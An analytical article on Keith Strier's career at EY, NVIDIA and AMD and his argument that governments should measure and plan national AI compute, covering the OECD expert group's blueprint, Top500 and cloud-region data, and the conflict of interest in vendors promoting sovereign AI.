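# Keith Strier on sovereign AI and national AI compute capacity

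## Keith Strier's career and his case for planning national AI compute

Keith Strier is a technology executive who advised governments on artificial intelligence (AI) at the consultancy EY and later managed relations with foreign governments at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Since September 2024 he has held a senior post at AMD, a rival of NVIDIA. He has also sat on public advisory bodies, including the US National AI Advisory Committee and an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). His main argument is that governments plan for AI without planning for the computers it runs on, and that each of them should work out how much computing power it has and how much it needs. This argument contributes to a wider movement for "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to build and run AI with infrastructure, data and skills under its own control, though people disagree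 about how much control that requires.

### From EY to NVIDIA and AMD

Most of the public record of Strier's career comes from his employers, so the job titles are more reliable than the praise. According to AMD, he has a bachelor's degree in industrial and labor relations from Cornell and a law degree from New York University, and was Deloitte's first global chief digital officer. He joined EY, another large consultancy, in 2014. In January 2018, EY made him Global and Americas AI Leader for its advisory business, in charge of strategy, the range of services, marketing messages and investments (EY 2018). VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs of national governments* later credited him with five years as EY's global AI leader, but he held that title for less than three years, since he had left for NVIDIA by October 2020. He did work on AI at EY before the promotion,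 and the notes to Beyond CUDA's *Why the World Needs AMD for Sovereign AI*, a podcast interview with him, date EY's first AI practice to 2016.

Estonia is the best documented of his government clients. A biography from his NVIDIA years, BootstrapLabs' *Keith Strier*, describes him as lead AI strategy adviser to Siim Sikkut, then the country's chief information officer. EY's *Welcome to e-Stonia* reports that the firm helped run the national AI taskforce, briefed it on policy and business trends, and helped the government choose a law firm to work on a legal framework for AI. None of these three tasks concerned computing hardware. In July 2019, the cabinet adopted *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021*, working from an expert group's proposals. There is less evidence of Strier's work for Malta. The Beyond CUDA notes mention his work on its AI strategy, but the strategy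 does not list him among the taskforce or working-group members. He may have advised from outside those bodies.

By October 2020 Strier was NVIDIA's vice president for worldwide AI initiatives, according to the OECD's *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020), a concept note that proposed him as a possible co-chair of the new group. NVIDIA's short biography, *Keith Strier*, lists his responsibilities as the company's "strategic and commercial engagements with foreign governments" and AI Nations, its programme of partnerships with them. The OECD's speaker page, also titled *Keith Strier*, adds the title of Head of Global Public Sector. His job at NVIDIA therefore included selling computing power to governments while he chaired a group that helped them decide how much they needed.

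AMD (2024) announced on 3 September 2024 that it had appointed Strier senior vice president for global AI markets. He reports to the chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, and works on AI deals with governments and companies, according to the release, which TelecomTV reproduces in *AMD appoints Keith Strier as senior VP of global AI markets*. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said his experience would help "accelerate adoption of AMD-powered solutions".

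AMD's biography of Strier somewhat overstates his role when it says he led the development of the first blueprint for domestic computing capacity. The acknowledgements in the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) list him as one of three co-chairs of the expert group at the time of publication and credit Celine Caira of the OECD's staff with leading the drafting.

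### Compute, and the two units for counting it

Strier (2021), in *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, defined AI compute as a stack of processors, servers, storage, networking and accompanying software, all designed for AI work. The most important processors are accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA and AMD sell.

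AI uses this equipment in two phases, training and inference. Training sets a model's internal values from data. Inference runs the finished model on new data, such as a question to a chatbot. A country that wants its hospitals and tax offices to use AI needs inference capacity, but it may never need a machine big enough to train a leading model.

People also often confuse two units, FLOP and FLOP/s. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a piece of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, and counting FLOP gives the size of a job. FLOP/s, or operations per second, gives the speed of a machine. According to Al Majalla's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a day. That speed is 3.64 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the job comes to about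 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine a tenth as fast would need ten days to do the same number of operations.

The distinction matters for any claim that a country has "enough" compute, because the capacity a country owns is a speed, while its researchers and companies need a quantity of work. Comparing the two requires multiplying the machines' speed by the time available and by the fraction of full speed they reach in practice, which is always less than one. Even the OECD blueprint's executive summary describes the compute required for training as a "number of mathematical operations" and then explains this as operations per second, which is a speed.

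### The argument of "Computing to win"

Strier set out his case most fully in *Computing to win*, an essay written with Saurabh Mishra, an economist who had worked at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published the essay and lists its date as 29 April 2021. The essay discloses that Strier was both chair of the OECD task force and an NVIDIA vice president.

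Mishra and Strier write that AI may generate trillions of dollars over a decade, but countries will not share equally in that value, and much will depend on how governments invest in the underlying infrastructure. They credit the public cloud (computing that companies such as Amazon rent out over the internet) with widening access. They also blame it for complacency, because officials have come to assume that AI compute will be available when they need it.

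They argue that national AI strategies deal almost exclusively with data and algorithms, and that no government leader can say how much domestic AI compute capacity the country has, how that compares with other nations, or whether it is enough for the country's AI ambitions. Without common definitions and data, they say, governments spend blindly. They quote Karine Perset, who ran the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, as saying that some member countries were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". They propose a national AI compute plan with sections on capacity, effectiveness (mainly skills and access to data) and resilience, including a continuity plan and possibly a strategic reserve of compute for essential public work.

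The three questions seem to be Strier's own contribution. They are absent from the OECD's concept note of October 2020, which only called compute "comparatively overlooked". In January 2021 he presented them to VentureBeat as what a president or prime minister would want to know, and he used them again in his process note for the task force and at the Atlantic Council's May panel, *Computing to win: Bridging the AI compute divide*. By April the first question had changed from asking about "AI infrastructure" to asking about "domestic" capacity. A country that rents all its computing from data centres abroad could give a respectable answer to the January version but would have to answer "none" to the April one. Strier conceded in his process note that there was no agreed definition of "domestic", for instance on whether it covered a foreign company's machines on national soil.

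A company that sells accelerators gains when governments conclude that they own too few, which is a good reason to check the evidence. But the complaint that policymakers neglect computing power did not originate with a vendor. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier described a policy debate that focused on data and algorithms and treated computing power as "a boring commodity".

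The weak point in the argument is its first step, from infrastructure to national wealth. AI needs compute, but it doesn't follow that a country captures more of AI's value by having more compute at home. Mishra and Strier offer no data on this, and little existed in early 2021. Perset told VentureBeat that if the task force produced a single metric, economists could look for correlations between investment in compute and measures such as income per head. The essay's statement that AI compute "will be a crucial driver of the future wealth of nations" was therefore a forecast, made before anyone had collected the data to test it.

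### What 269 words can prove

They supported the claim of neglect with a survey of forty national AI plans. The plans averaged 23,202 words, of which 269 were in sections on AI compute. From these word counts they concluded that 98.8 percent of the content of national strategies "focuses on vision" and only 1.2 percent on the infrastructure to carry it out.

The arithmetic is right and the gap is striking. If anything, the average overstates how much of a typical plan covers compute, because it is pulled up by the particularly comprehensive sections that Mishra and Strier identify in four countries' plans (France, Norway, India and Singapore). But the other 98.8 percent is mislabelled. Mishra and Strier themselves describe the plans as also covering education, the use of AI in public services, the modernisation of older industries and responsible AI. Some of that is practical work, and some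 even belongs in the compute plan they recommend, whose section on effectiveness would include science teaching, retraining and open data policies.

It is also unclear which documents they counted. They cite more than sixty national strategies published between June 2017 and December 2020. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from a project that Mishra had helped to manage, left out broader digital and innovation strategies and found Canada's and just over thirty more by the same date. Perset put the number of countries with "something like" a strategy at about eighty. A sample of forty may well include documents that the AI Index would have excluded as too general, and a general digital strategy would naturally contain little about accelerators.

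A larger difficulty is that counting words in AI strategies measures attention rather than spending or need. The essay itself reports that the United States, Europe, China and Japan were investing substantially in exascale supercomputers, which can perform 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Much of that money came through science and supercomputing budgets, which the word counts would miss. The European Union's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, had a planned budget of around €1 billion for 2019 to 2026. Mishra and Strier could fairly reply that a supercomputer bought for climate scientists is not a plan for AI, and that Perset's worry was about money spent without measurement. That argument is better than the one from word counts, but it concerns coordination, and "neglect" is too strong a word for it.

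*Malta: The Ultimate AI Launchpad* (Government of Malta, 2019), launched on 3 October 2019, gives compute about one page out of more than fifty, but that page contains four of the strategy's 72 numbered actions, or 5.6 percent. The government undertook to widen access to high-performance computing through the cloud, local machines and European facilities; to study how much the country needed; to use its existing government cloud for smaller AI projects; and to test a small supercomputer cluster on the island. It would move demand to a national machine in 2022 only if the cloud proved to be worse value. Though brief, this is a sensible compute plan for a country of Malta's size, and it addresses whether the country has enough compute more than a year before Strier raised that question with VentureBeat.

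Mishra and Strier liken the plans they surveyed to a transport strategy in which roads and bridges get under 2 percent of the recommendations. This switches from counting words to counting recommendations, which gives quite a different number for Malta. The comparison also assumes the disputed point that a country needs compute within its borders. Roads have to be in the country that uses them, but a researcher in Valletta can train a model on a machine in Finland. There may be good reasons to want the machine at home, such as secrecy, law, or fear that a foreign supplier will cut off access, but each needs its own argument. Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI who joined the OECD task force, chose a better comparison when he told VentureBeat that it would be hard to make policy on electricity or oil if no one measured them. Even countries that import all their oil measure it, so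 Clark's comparison supports measuring compute without settling who should own it.

The essay's recommendations are more moderate and more qualified than its transport analogy. Mishra and Strier say partnerships with public cloud providers complement domestic investment and are "not in competition" with it, and they favour a mix of public, private and government-controlled infrastructure. They also concede that a nation might acquire enough compute but lack the skills and surrounding industry to use it, in which case "more public investment may not lead to more public benefit".

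### Whether governments still neglect compute

The 2021 complaint no longer describes government attention accurately. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) already listed investment in domestic compute among the ways governments were trying to steer AI. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) described many countries moving quickly to build public AI resources, including cloud computing. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks projects that combine an explicit national purpose with material public investment in domestic compute, models or data, and shows governments pursuing them around the world. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put this year's worldwide spending on data centres, by companies and governments together, at almost $1 trillion.

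None of these works repeats the survey of forty plans, so there is no new figure to compare with the 1.2 percent. The change has not reached every country. The OECD still writes on its undated page *AI compute* that many national strategies do not address domestic capacity.

The complaint that countries don't measure their compute has held up better. The 2023 blueprint repeated the phrase "blind spot" and stated that no country had sufficient data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it. When the OECD introduced a later working paper, it wrote that countries now treat compute as a strategic asset "without systematically tracking its distribution, availability and access", in a passage reposted in The Living Library's *The geography of AI compute*. So governments have started buying compute, but most still lack the figures to answer Strier's three questions.

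## How the OECD group proposed to measure and plan a country's AI compute

In October 2020, OECD staff proposed a task force to measure and compare the supply of AI computing in each country and region. Their concept note lists the organizations they meant to invite, including the chipmakers NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and public bodies such as the US National Science Foundation. Involving the suppliers was practical because they hold much of the data on who has which chips and, as the OECD later noted, sometimes treat it as commercially sensitive. But they had the same commercial interest in the outcome as Strier's employer.

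In a 2021 process note, Strier widened the task, promising a framework for measuring domestic capacity, a tool for comparing countries, and a model for judging whether a country's capacity was sufficient for goals such as economic growth, science and disaster response. He wanted officials without technical training to be able to use the framework, and accepted that it would not be exhaustive. He listed several possible methods: adding up the performance of a country's machines, sorting the machines into classes, or combining several inputs into one score. He also considered asking for new kinds of submissions to MLPerf, a benchmark that measures how fast machines train and run AI models.

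The group began meeting in April 2021 and became the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate. When its blueprint came out in 2023, Strier's co-chairs were Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Tamsin Heath, a British government official. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, contributed to Caira's draft. The membership list of February 2023 has 61 names, including OECD staff, with 16 of them under business. NVIDIA had two seats, Intel, Amazon and Microsoft had one each, and AMD and Google had none.

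Strier supplied much of the blueprint's structure, although AMD overstates his role. The blueprint is built around his three questions and divides a national plan into capacity, effectiveness and resilience, as his April 2021 essay with Mishra had done.

### From supply and demand to a plan

The OECD group's blueprint starts with current supply. Officials should find out how much computing equipment the country has, how much of it can run AI, who provides it, and how much is available to users. For demand, they should ask which industries and researchers need compute, for which applications, and whether for training or inference. They should then estimate future supply, using forecasts of better hardware, and future demand, using the ambitions of the national AI strategy. After that they should keep monitoring both, because machines become obsolete and needs change.

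The blueprint has no formula for comparing supply with demand, but its possible indicators include benchmark speeds, utilisation rates and the compute that AI systems need, which are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose a public cluster has a top speed of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, AI researchers get it for half the year (about 15.8 million seconds), and their programs run at 30 percent of top speed. The cluster then supplies 10¹⁷ × 0.3 × 1.58 × 10⁷, or about 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP a year, roughly one and a half times the compute used to train GPT-3. In a year it could run ten projects that each need a tenth of GPT-3's training compute, but a single project needing a hundred times that compute would take about 66 years.

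Supply is easier to calculate than demand, at least for a public machine. Demand depends on what people would do with more compute, which depends in turn on what they have to pay for it. A university that needs a thousand accelerators when they are free may need only fifty when it has to rent them. The group lists the effect of cost on demand among its questions but offers no way to estimate it, so the model of sufficiency Strier had promised is still missing.

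Besides capacity, the plan covers effectiveness and resilience. Effectiveness includes skilled staff, law, research, and the cost and rules of access. Problems with any of these can leave an expensive machine underused. Resilience includes the location and ownership of the machines, their supply chains, their security and their environmental impact. On most of these points the blueprint gives officials questions to answer rather than targets to meet. This makes it adaptable, but two governments could follow it faithfully and produce figures that can't be compared.

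The group's most useful advice is probably its distinction between scaling up and scaling out. Scaling up means buying a few large systems, which can train the biggest models, while scaling out means buying many small ones so that more students, researchers and firms can use them. Thailand and Indonesia have scaled out, with government support for small AI clusters at several universities. The group even suggests that governments consider subsidising powerful laptops. The better approach depends on what a country wants AI for.

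### What counts as domestic

Strier had left the task force to decide what counts as domestic. Two years later, the OECD blueprint repeated the question almost word for word and left it to "policy makers".

Compute can be located in one country, owned in another and used in a third, which makes it hard to assign to any one of them. If an American company runs a data centre near Madrid, Spanish law applies on the site, but the company decides which customers get the chips, and most of them may be in other countries. If Spain's weather service rents a machine in Norway for its exclusive use, it has the compute, but the machine is under Norwegian jurisdiction. The blueprint defines national AI compute capacity as all the resources that can support AI in pursuit of national goals, which seems to include the Norwegian machine. It also suggests that capacity could be called "sovereign" if it is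 subject to domestic law, which fits the Madrid data centre better. By these definitions a country could have a lot of national capacity and very little sovereign capacity. Supercomputers that several countries share add to the confusion.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) use three separate measures instead of choosing one definition: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. The Madrid data centre would count as Spanish on the first measure and American on the second. Separate figures are more informative than a single total, and they let a government decide which kind of dependence worries it, including dependence on foreign-made chips.

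### What a count of supercomputers misses

To compare countries, the OECD group used the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. In November 2022 China had 162 of the 500 machines, or 32 percent, and the United States had 127, or 25 percent. But when the group added up the machines' tested speeds, the United States had 44 percent of the total, Japan 13 percent and China 11 percent. The average American machine on the list was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one.

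Even the total speed is a poor guide to AI capacity. The list ranks machines by Linpack, a test of solving linear equations, and does not record how much of their time goes to AI. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, so a country can appear to lose capacity when its laboratories stop submitting. The list also consists mainly of scientific computers. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that the boom in generative AI has run mostly on companies' private clusters and the public cloud.

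Adding up speeds also hides the difference between scaling up and scaling out. Ten supercomputers with the same combined speed as one large machine can't do the same work, because a single job can't run across all ten. Memory, networking and software also affect what a machine can do, and a chip that is excellent at one task may be mediocre at another. The OECD group reported that this complexity had made it impossible to define an "all-encompassing unit of AI compute". A government can still report speeds, chip types and utilisation separately, but it can't reduce them to one number that ranks it against other countries, which is roughly what Strier's question about comparing countries calls for.

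### The 2022 survey

The expert group also surveyed organisations in March and April 2022. Of those that answered the relevant questions, 27 percent had metrics and tools to measure their AI compute, and 31 percent did not measure it. 52 percent had trouble getting enough compute. 44 percent named cost as a main barrier, 20 percent named expertise and 13 percent named availability.

These percentages are based on few responses. The OECD text refers to 118 complete responses, but according to the annex, that count includes partial ones. Only 78 people answered the question about measurement, so the 27 percent amounts to about 21 respondents. The question about trouble with access had 77 answers and the one about barriers had 108. The survey was aimed at people who already knew about AI compute. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents came from organisations with more than 250 people, and only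 5 percent were in Asia and 2 percent in Africa. The survey can't be used to estimate how common these problems were in any country, and it predates the rush for accelerators that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The answers on barriers don't fit well with the idea that a country's main problem is a lack of machines within its borders. A grant to rent compute could help a laboratory that can't afford it, wherever the machines are. Cost and availability are connected, because scarcity raises prices. But the result supports considering subsidies before construction, and the World Bank's suggestions include both regional data centres and compute subsidies for researchers and smaller firms.

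### The environmental footprint

The "climate" in the group's name refers to its other report, the OECD's *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022). Strier was again a co-chair, and Caira led the drafting with Johannes Leon Kirnberger, a consultant on AI and climate. Experts from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, also took part.

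The report separates direct effects from indirect ones. Direct effects come from making, transporting, running and disposing of the equipment. They are mostly harmful, since every stage consumes energy, water or raw materials. Indirect effects come from what people do with AI, and they can be good, as when a system helps a power grid use less fuel, or bad, as when one encourages people to consume more. Direct and indirect effects are difficult to compare because a meter can record a data centre's electricity use, but estimating the fuel saved requires guessing what would have happened without the AI.

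The group found five gaps in measurement and based its recommendations on them. It called for common standards and more data from countries, companies and individual AI models. It wanted statisticians to separate AI from other computing, which is hard when the same machine runs climate simulations and trains neural networks. It also wanted researchers to study manufacturing, waste, water and biodiversity, as well as the electricity and emissions of running machines. Finally, it wanted more transparency and more work on poorer countries, because experts from rich countries had done most of the analysis while emerging economies were likely to suffer disproportionate harm.

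The report's energy figures are now mostly out of date. Data centres were using about 1 percent of the world's electricity, a share that had stayed flat, and AI accounted for a small part of it. At Google, machine learning used about 15 percent of the company's energy. Governments and companies have since begun building data centres on a far larger scale, but AI's energy use is still poorly measured. The OECD's *AI Compute and the Environment* page describes the group as still gathering data on it from the industry.

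*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats compute as the part of sovereign AI with the heaviest physical footprint. A country that moves its computing from a data centre abroad to one at home also takes on the demand for electricity and water. Whether the move helps or harms the environment overall depends partly on how clean the two countries' power grids are.

### Measuring the public cloud after all

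In 2021 Strier doubted that anyone could easily measure the public cloud by country, given its "borderless nature". He suggested collecting data instead on national AI plans that include the cloud, partnerships between governments and cloud providers, and government work intended for the cloud, though none of these measures compute. The OECD later did measure the public cloud, in a working paper with researchers connected to Oxford, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Caira was one of its five authors.

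Their method uses information that cloud providers publish for customers. Providers group their data centres into geographic "regions", and customers have to choose a region and a type of chip, so providers list where their regions are and which chips each one offers. Researchers can add this information up by country. According to the OECD post that The Living Library shared, the full method covers nine providers that together account for over 70 percent of the world's spending on public cloud. The method shows where the machines are but not who uses them, so Strier's point about borders still applies to demand.

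The results come from a 2023 pilot of six American and Chinese providers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues had published the details a year before the OECD paper. They found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, and 101 of these, in 30 economies, offered at least one of the NVIDIA GPUs they were looking for. The three main types were the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, the most powerful at the time.

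| Cloud regions offering GPUs, October 2023 | China | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the GPUs counted | 27 | 22 | 52 |
| V100 | 19 | 17 | 45 |
| A100 | 9 | 18 | 21 |
| H100 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

As with supercomputers, China leads on a simple count, but the United States leads when the quality of the machines is taken into account. American export controls explain part of China's shortage of newer chips, but not why most other countries had only older ones. Thirteen OECD members hosted chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more hosted chips suitable only for running them. The other 21 had no public cloud AI compute by this measure.

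A country among the 21 could still have AI compute. Finland, for example, had one of the ten fastest supercomputers in the world in November 2022. The census also left out chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's. The more serious limitation is that it records which chips a region offers but not how many, so a region with a handful of H100s counts the same as one with thousands. Cloud companies treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would give numbers. The experts generally expected American regions to have more of any given chip. If they are right, the American lead is larger than the table suggests.

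The OECD has since automated the collection with software that queries seven providers for each "availability zone", a smaller unit than a region, and includes many of the chips that the pilot missed. The OECD puts each zone into one of four tiers according to the best chip on offer, or into a separate category if it has no GPU. The top tier contains everything the OECD considers capable of training, from the A100 of 2020 to NVIDIA's much newer B300. A country with a single zone and a few A100s would therefore have 100 percent of its zones in the top tier, while a country with thousands of B300s in half its zones would have 50 percent. The figures are useful for showing which countries have no suitable cloud chips, but they are a bad basis for ranking the countries that have them.

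The OECD planned to use the cloud data in a broader index of national AI capabilities, which it published in February 2026 as *The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026). The index combines many indicators into a composite, one of the methods Strier had suggested in 2021. A composite can make countries easier to compare, but it can't fill in the missing chip counts.

### The prediction that compute would leave the data centre

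Strier's process note also cites, without a source, a prediction that within a few years 80 percent of the world's AI compute would move out of data centres and the cloud to "the edge", meaning phones, cameras, vehicles and other connected devices. In the same paragraph he wrote that the task force would start with data centres, because measuring compute across trillions of devices was impractical. If the prediction had been right, measuring data centres would soon have covered only about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

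The prediction had some basis. The OECD blueprint explains that a finished model can often run on a phone, and that inference over a model's lifetime usually takes more compute than training. If most inference had moved to people's devices, most AI compute could have moved with it. But the blueprint does not repeat the 80 percent figure, and the prediction left unclear whether that figure referred to the total speed of the chips or the amount of work they do.

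No one seems to have measured the share directly, but indirect evidence now makes the 80 percent figure look like a bad forecast. Companies and governments are still spending heavily on data centres. Cloud companies also offer chips made specifically for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, which they would have less reason to do if most inference had moved out of their data centres. Spending alone can't settle the matter, because billions of phones also contain some AI hardware.

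## Strier's promotion of sovereign AI at NVIDIA and AMD, and the objections

At NVIDIA, Strier sold compute to governments mainly through AI Nations, which the company dates to 2019. The programme combined hardware with training and help with national planning, so it is hard to separate the advice from the sales.

### What AI Nations offered

Thailand was the first country in Southeast Asia to join. In December 2020, NVIDIA (2020) signed a memorandum of understanding with six Thai universities. The company promised to help develop the national AI strategy and a compute plan, and offered training, joint research and support for start-ups. In return, the universities would "support the adoption of NVIDIA's accelerated computing platforms" and explore linking DGX machines, NVIDIA's ready-built AI servers, into one large virtual supercomputer. At least one of the six, CMKL University, was already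 a customer. Two months earlier, NVIDIA (2020) had announced a DGX cluster there, intended as the central node of a national research network.

So NVIDIA was helping to plan a country's AI strategy while some of that country's leading universities agreed to promote the company's products. NVIDIA did not disclose the price or the number of machines.

In January 2022, NVIDIA and Indonesia's education ministry agreed to train lecturers and more than 20,000 students over five years (NVIDIA 2022). The ministry's new AI centre would get DGX machines with a combined speed of 25 petaFLOPS, or 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At 30 percent of that speed, they would need about 16 months to do the computation used to train GPT-3. The cluster would be reasonable for teaching and small research projects, but Indonesia could not have used it to compete with the leading AI companies. The announcement quotes Strier but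 does not name AI Nations or disclose who paid.

Later projects were much larger. Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, an NVIDIA explainer from early 2024, describes a French machine with 1,016 H100s, owned by the cloud company Scaleway. Futurum's *NVIDIA Q4 FY 2026 Earnings Highlight Durable AI Infrastructure Demand* reports that NVIDIA's sovereign AI revenue passed $30 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, more than triple the year before. That was about 14 percent of the company's total revenue of $215.9 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). AMD's *More About Keith* credits Strier with building NVIDIA's sovereign AI business, but he had left well before that financial year began. The main contributors to the $30 billion were the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Canada and Singapore, which are all rich, while Strier's argument is mostly about countries that have almost no compute.

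### The case for building at home

He made that argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a short text for the 2022 World Governments Summit, an annual meeting in Dubai. He wrote that a nation's gains from AI would depend on its domestic capacity "to produce and consume AI", balanced with rules for responsible use. Only 31 of the United Nations' 193 members had a supercomputer on the Top500 list, and he concluded from this that 80 percent of governments could not train a large AI model within their borders, so they had to import foreign models and pay royalties on them.

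The percentage is about right, since 162 of 193 is 84 percent, but the conclusion is much weaker. A country can have AI compute without appearing in the Top500, which leaves out most commercial clouds. It can also have a machine near the bottom of the list that is too slow to train a large model in a useful time. And a government with no supercomputer doesn't have to pay royalties, because it can rent machines abroad to train its own model or run one that the developer has released for free.

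Strier went further in TechRadar's *Why sovereign AI infrastructure is driving worldwide adoption of Generative AI*, an opinion article from his NVIDIA years. He compared AI infrastructure to energy and water grids and wrote that countries that fail to invest "resign themselves to dependency". He wanted European governments to build "AI factories", NVIDIA's name for data centres designed for AI. He recommended telecoms companies such as Orange and BT as partners because they already run secure data centres near cities and are used to large, repeated investments. In 2021 he had proposed a mix of domestic machines and public cloud and had asked governments to find out whether they had enough compute, but in this article he assumed that they didn't.

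His most appealing argument in the article is that the concentration of computing power prevents many nations from building models that understand their own languages. Most popular AI tools work best in English, and there is a good case for spending public money on models for other languages. But much of what such a model needs is text, recordings and people who know the language, and a country can pay for those without owning the computers.

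People often attribute the idea of sovereign AI to NVIDIA's founder, Jensen Huang, who made the term famous. At the same summit in February 2024, Huang said that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence (Caulfield, *NVIDIA CEO*). He was mainly talking about culture and ownership, and he advised leaders to put their country's language and data into a national language model. Strier's 2022 text is about economic growth and the unequal distribution of machines, and it counts both using and producing AI as part of a country's capacity. They also disagree about the price. Huang told the summit "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard", whereas Strier's TechRadar article calls for "generational investments", a description that fits the later spending better.

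The distinction affects which criticisms apply to him. *The sovereignty trap* (2024), from DFRLab, a lab that studies digital threats to democracy, warns that governments could use national AI systems to spread an official ideology, and that talk of sovereignty helps authoritarian states that want more control over the internet. The paper says in a note that it concentrates on data, so its warning applies more to Huang's national language models than to Strier's count of supercomputers. It doesn't name Strier, but he may have contributed to its main target, NVIDIA's explainer on sovereign AI. The English version credits Angie Lee, but NVIDIA's Brazilian site lists the Portuguese version under Strier's name.

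### Silicon diversity

At AMD, Strier still argues for national infrastructure but has added a warning about depending on one supplier. He calls the alternative "silicon diversity". In early 2026, he told a summit for American government contractors in his closing keynote, "You have to build supercomputers," and "You do not want to lock in your future to one platform," according to ExecutiveBiz's *AI Sovereignty Is Key to National Security, Says AMD Global AI Leader*.

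AMD as a company takes the same position. Its *Open Ecosystems* (2025), which does not mention Strier, calls open ecosystems and silicon diversity the best path to digital sovereignty. NVIDIA now seems less keen on the term "sovereign AI". Its *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities* (2026) reuses much of Lee's explainer but replaces the term with phrases such as "AI capabilities".

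Lock-in is a risk. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries*, describes 35 European machines, some running and some only announced, all using NVIDIA's chips. Programmers who write for one company's chips often have to rewrite and retest their software before it runs well on another's. The longer a laboratory uses a single platform, the more work it has to redo if it leaves, and the supplier can factor this into its prices.

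Strier also told the summit that all the world's supercomputing capability is in 34 countries. ExecutiveBiz gives no source for the number, and it has not been confirmed against the latest Top500 list. If he was updating his 2022 figure of 31, then 34 is the number of countries with at least one of the 500 fastest machines. In that case "all" is wrong, because the count leaves out countries whose supercomputers are too slow to make the list.

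He is right about the concentration, and a count of countries understates it, because a country with one machine counts the same as a country with more than a hundred. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 86 percent of the systems and 97 percent of the capacity in the June 2025 Top500 list. The World Bank classes China as a middle-income country, so China's listed machines had at most 3 percent of the capacity, down from 11 percent in November 2022. Faster American and European machines account for some of that drop, but Chinese laboratories have probably also kept their best systems off the list.

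His forecast in the same speech, of "10,000 times more compute capacity than we have today", is even harder to check, because ExecutiveBiz reports no date for it. Growing that much requires a little more than thirteen doublings, which would take about thirteen years if capacity doubled every year and less than seven if it doubled every six months.

The forecast also complicates his advice to build. If a country has 1 percent of the world's compute today and buys nothing more, it would have 0.0001 percent after the world's total grew 10,000 times. A government that accepts the forecast should therefore treat a supercomputer as the first of several purchases and ask whether it can afford the rest.

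### An adviser who sells the remedy

Strier's conflict of interest was public. During his NVIDIA years, his biography on the OECD's events site listed both his commercial business with foreign governments and his public advisory posts. The conflict could still have affected the evidence he presented.

Strier's commercial interest doesn't seem to have affected his account of the basic facts. Anyone can check how many countries appear in the Top500, and university researchers, who don't sell chips, have found a similar concentration in the public cloud. His TechRadar article also cites some independent support, a review commissioned by the British government that concluded the United Kingdom needed its own computing capability.

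The conflict matters more for what he concludes from those facts. His move to AMD is a rough test, because his employer changed while the problem stayed much the same. He still argued for national infrastructure after the move, but his advice about suppliers changed. At NVIDIA he recommended a "full-stack" platform and led a programme whose Thai partners agreed to promote one company's products. Depending on a single supplier was already risky then, but he seems to have made that risk a public theme only after joining NVIDIA's main competitor. The change may have an innocent explanation, since AMD was a weaker alternative in 2020 and he may have changed jobs partly because he had changed his mind. Even so, a government should not rely on him to choose between suppliers.

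He could also have been more open about his roles in 2022. His summit text cites the OECD's task force on the "compute divide" as if it were outside support, but he was leading that task force, and the text gives only his NVIDIA titles. The essay he wrote with Mishra a year earlier had disclosed both roles.

Most critics of the sales motive behind sovereign AI have targeted NVIDIA or Huang. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* accuses large technology companies of selling "sovereignty as a service". ABI Research's *Sovereign AI Has Emerged as an Extension from Cloud Sovereignty* calls NVIDIA's announcements a "market-making tour" but still finds merit in sovereign AI, since countries need more compute and local machines help them control their data. A government should never rely on the vendor to estimate how much compute it needs.

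### Who controls a machine at home

A second objection is that a country can build data centres and remain as dependent as before. The best evidence on this is research by Hawkins and colleagues, which separates where the data centres are, who owns them and who supplies the chips. They studied nine large cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe. Of the providers' 225 cloud regions, 132 had AI accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. These were in 33 countries, of which 24 had hardware suitable for training and nine could only run finished models. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

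Ownership is much more concentrated than location. The figures by operator come from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

| Cloud regions with AI accelerators | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located there | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
| Run by companies from there | 87 | 39 | 6 | not studied |

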